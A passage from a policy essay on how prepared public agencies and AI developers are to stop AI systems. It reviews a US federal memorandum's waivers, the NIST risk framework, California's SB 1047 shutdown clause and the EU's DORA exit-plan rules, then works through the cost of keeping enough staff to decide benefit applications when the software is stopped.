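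The memorandum does not explain what "safely" means. It requires a fail-safe only where practicable and consistent with the agency's existing practices. Under the memorandum, the impact assessment should cover the effects of using or not using AI, which an agency could treat as a prompt to measure its dependence on AI. Like the EU's recital, the memorandum does not cover software that follows only human-defined rules.

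Its waivers are a larger weakness. An agency's chief AI officer may waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must confirm the waiver each year, and the agency must publish a summary. Waivers protect users from a sudden stop, but an agency can qualify because it cannot manage without the system, and it does not have to reduce that dependence before the next confirmation. The Pentagon's exemptions for units that relied on Claude had the same flaw. A better waiver would expire unless the agency had built and tested a fallback.

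The *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023, recommends procedures for decommissioning AI safely, clear responsibility for deactivating systems that do not perform as intended, and contingency plans for failures of high-risk AI from outside suppliers. But it is voluntary and sets no stopping time, staffing level or limit on harm, so an agency could follow it without knowing how many cases its staff can decide in a week.

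The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers to prepare for shutdown before training any AI model that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer would have needed the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown" of the training, the model and any modified versions under its control, and a written account of when it would do so. When shutting a model down, the developer would have had to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

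This clause recognised the right problem but placed the duty on the developer, which could do little about it. A developer may not know which hospitals or benefits offices rely on its model, and by the time it shuts the model down, it is too late for those organisations to train anyone. The bill did not require customers to prepare. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, according to Plural Policy, a legislation tracker. Exactly a year later he signed a narrower law on transparency, described in the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). That law does not require developers to be able to shut a model down.

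### Banks already have to plan their exit

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, comes much closer to requiring readiness for shutdown. A firm must be able to leave a technology supplier without disrupting its business, breaking other rules or harming "the continuity and quality of services provided to clients" (text reproduced by Springlex). It must document an exit plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. It must also identify alternatives and plan the move to them. Its contract must provide for a transition period during which the supplier keeps working (clause quoted by Unified Compliance).

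These duties concern services that support critical or important functions, and they set no single deadline for completing an exit. The trade publication FinTech Global's *DORA compliance* proposes a practical test of whether the firm can change suppliers within the time its customers can do without the function. It also warns that lawyers may finish their part while operations staff still have an unrealistic timetable.

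Compliance seems uneven. Early inspections led by the ECB often found exit plans that were too generic or untested, according to Orbiq's *DORA Exit Strategy & Exit Plan Template* (2026). Orbiq publishes templates for such plans, so it has an interest in this finding, but untested plans are a familiar problem in other fields.

An exit plan also differs from a fallback, which keeps a service running during an outage. The lawyers Lalone and Watson cite two multi-hour failures in late 2025, at Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, as reasons to have tested exit plans. But a bank could not have moved to a new supplier within hours. It needed a fallback to keep serving customers that day, and an exit plan would have helped only if the failure had lasted. The guaranteed changeover period has a similar limit, because a supplier cannot keep providing a model that a court or government has ordered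 it to withdraw.

A public body could adopt most of the exit rules in the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act with little change. It would have to add a fallback for the first day, a limit on how long applicants may wait, and permission to use the replacement.

### Does spare capacity cancel the savings?

An office automates partly to employ fewer people, and keeping enough staff to do without the software reduces that saving. The example office would need 160 officers without the software. Suppose that with it, the office could manage with 20, who handle the cases the software can't decide. Automation then saves 140 posts. If the office keeps 120 officers to limit waits to a week, it saves only 40.

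Keeping extra officers in case the system stops is expensive. If each costs $70,000 a year and the office has one four-week stop every ten years, raising the number from 60 to 120 costs $42 million over the decade. By the earlier backlog arithmetic, this cuts applicants' total waiting time from 240,000 weeks to 48,000, assuming the extra officers return to other work after the restart. Each week of waiting avoided therefore costs about $219, which is probably too much when the applicant has savings but a low price for keeping a family from losing its home.

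Between stops, the 120 officers can hear appeals, visit applicants, answer phones and check samples of the software's decisions, all of which the office could postpone for a few weeks. The cost of the reserve is then the officers' pay minus the value of that work. The office must choose carefully which work to postpone. Michigan moved its fraud investigators to other duties just as it was weakening its other controls.

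The fallback can also do a simpler job than the software. If a simple rule could safely approve the half of applications that are clearly eligible, officers would have only 4,000 a week to decide, and 60 officers could keep the longest wait to a week. But the remaining cases would be harder, and if each officer decided only 30 a week, the office would need 100 officers to keep the same limit. The office could also pay applicants provisionally after a short identity check. Twenty officers each making 400 checks a week could cover all 8,000 applicants while their colleagues made the full decisions, though some of the money would go to people who were not entitled to it.

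A faster restart may be the best value. If the office could decide 10,000 applications a week after a stop instead of 9,000, it would cut the total waiting time by 100,000 weeks without adding to its original 60 officers. That is more than half of what 60 extra officers would achieve, and the office would pay for the faster pace only during the ten weeks of catching up.

The objection also has little force against functions that are safe to stop. A system that cancels payments, for example, can be stopped without a reserve of officers. A separate switch, a named official and good records cost little, and they would have prevented much of the harm from the Australian penalties and Michigan's false fraud findings. Readiness is expensive only for functions such as approvals, where people go without help if the system stops. An office that saves money by keeping no reserve for these functions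 leaves applicants to fall behind on rent if the software ever has to stop.
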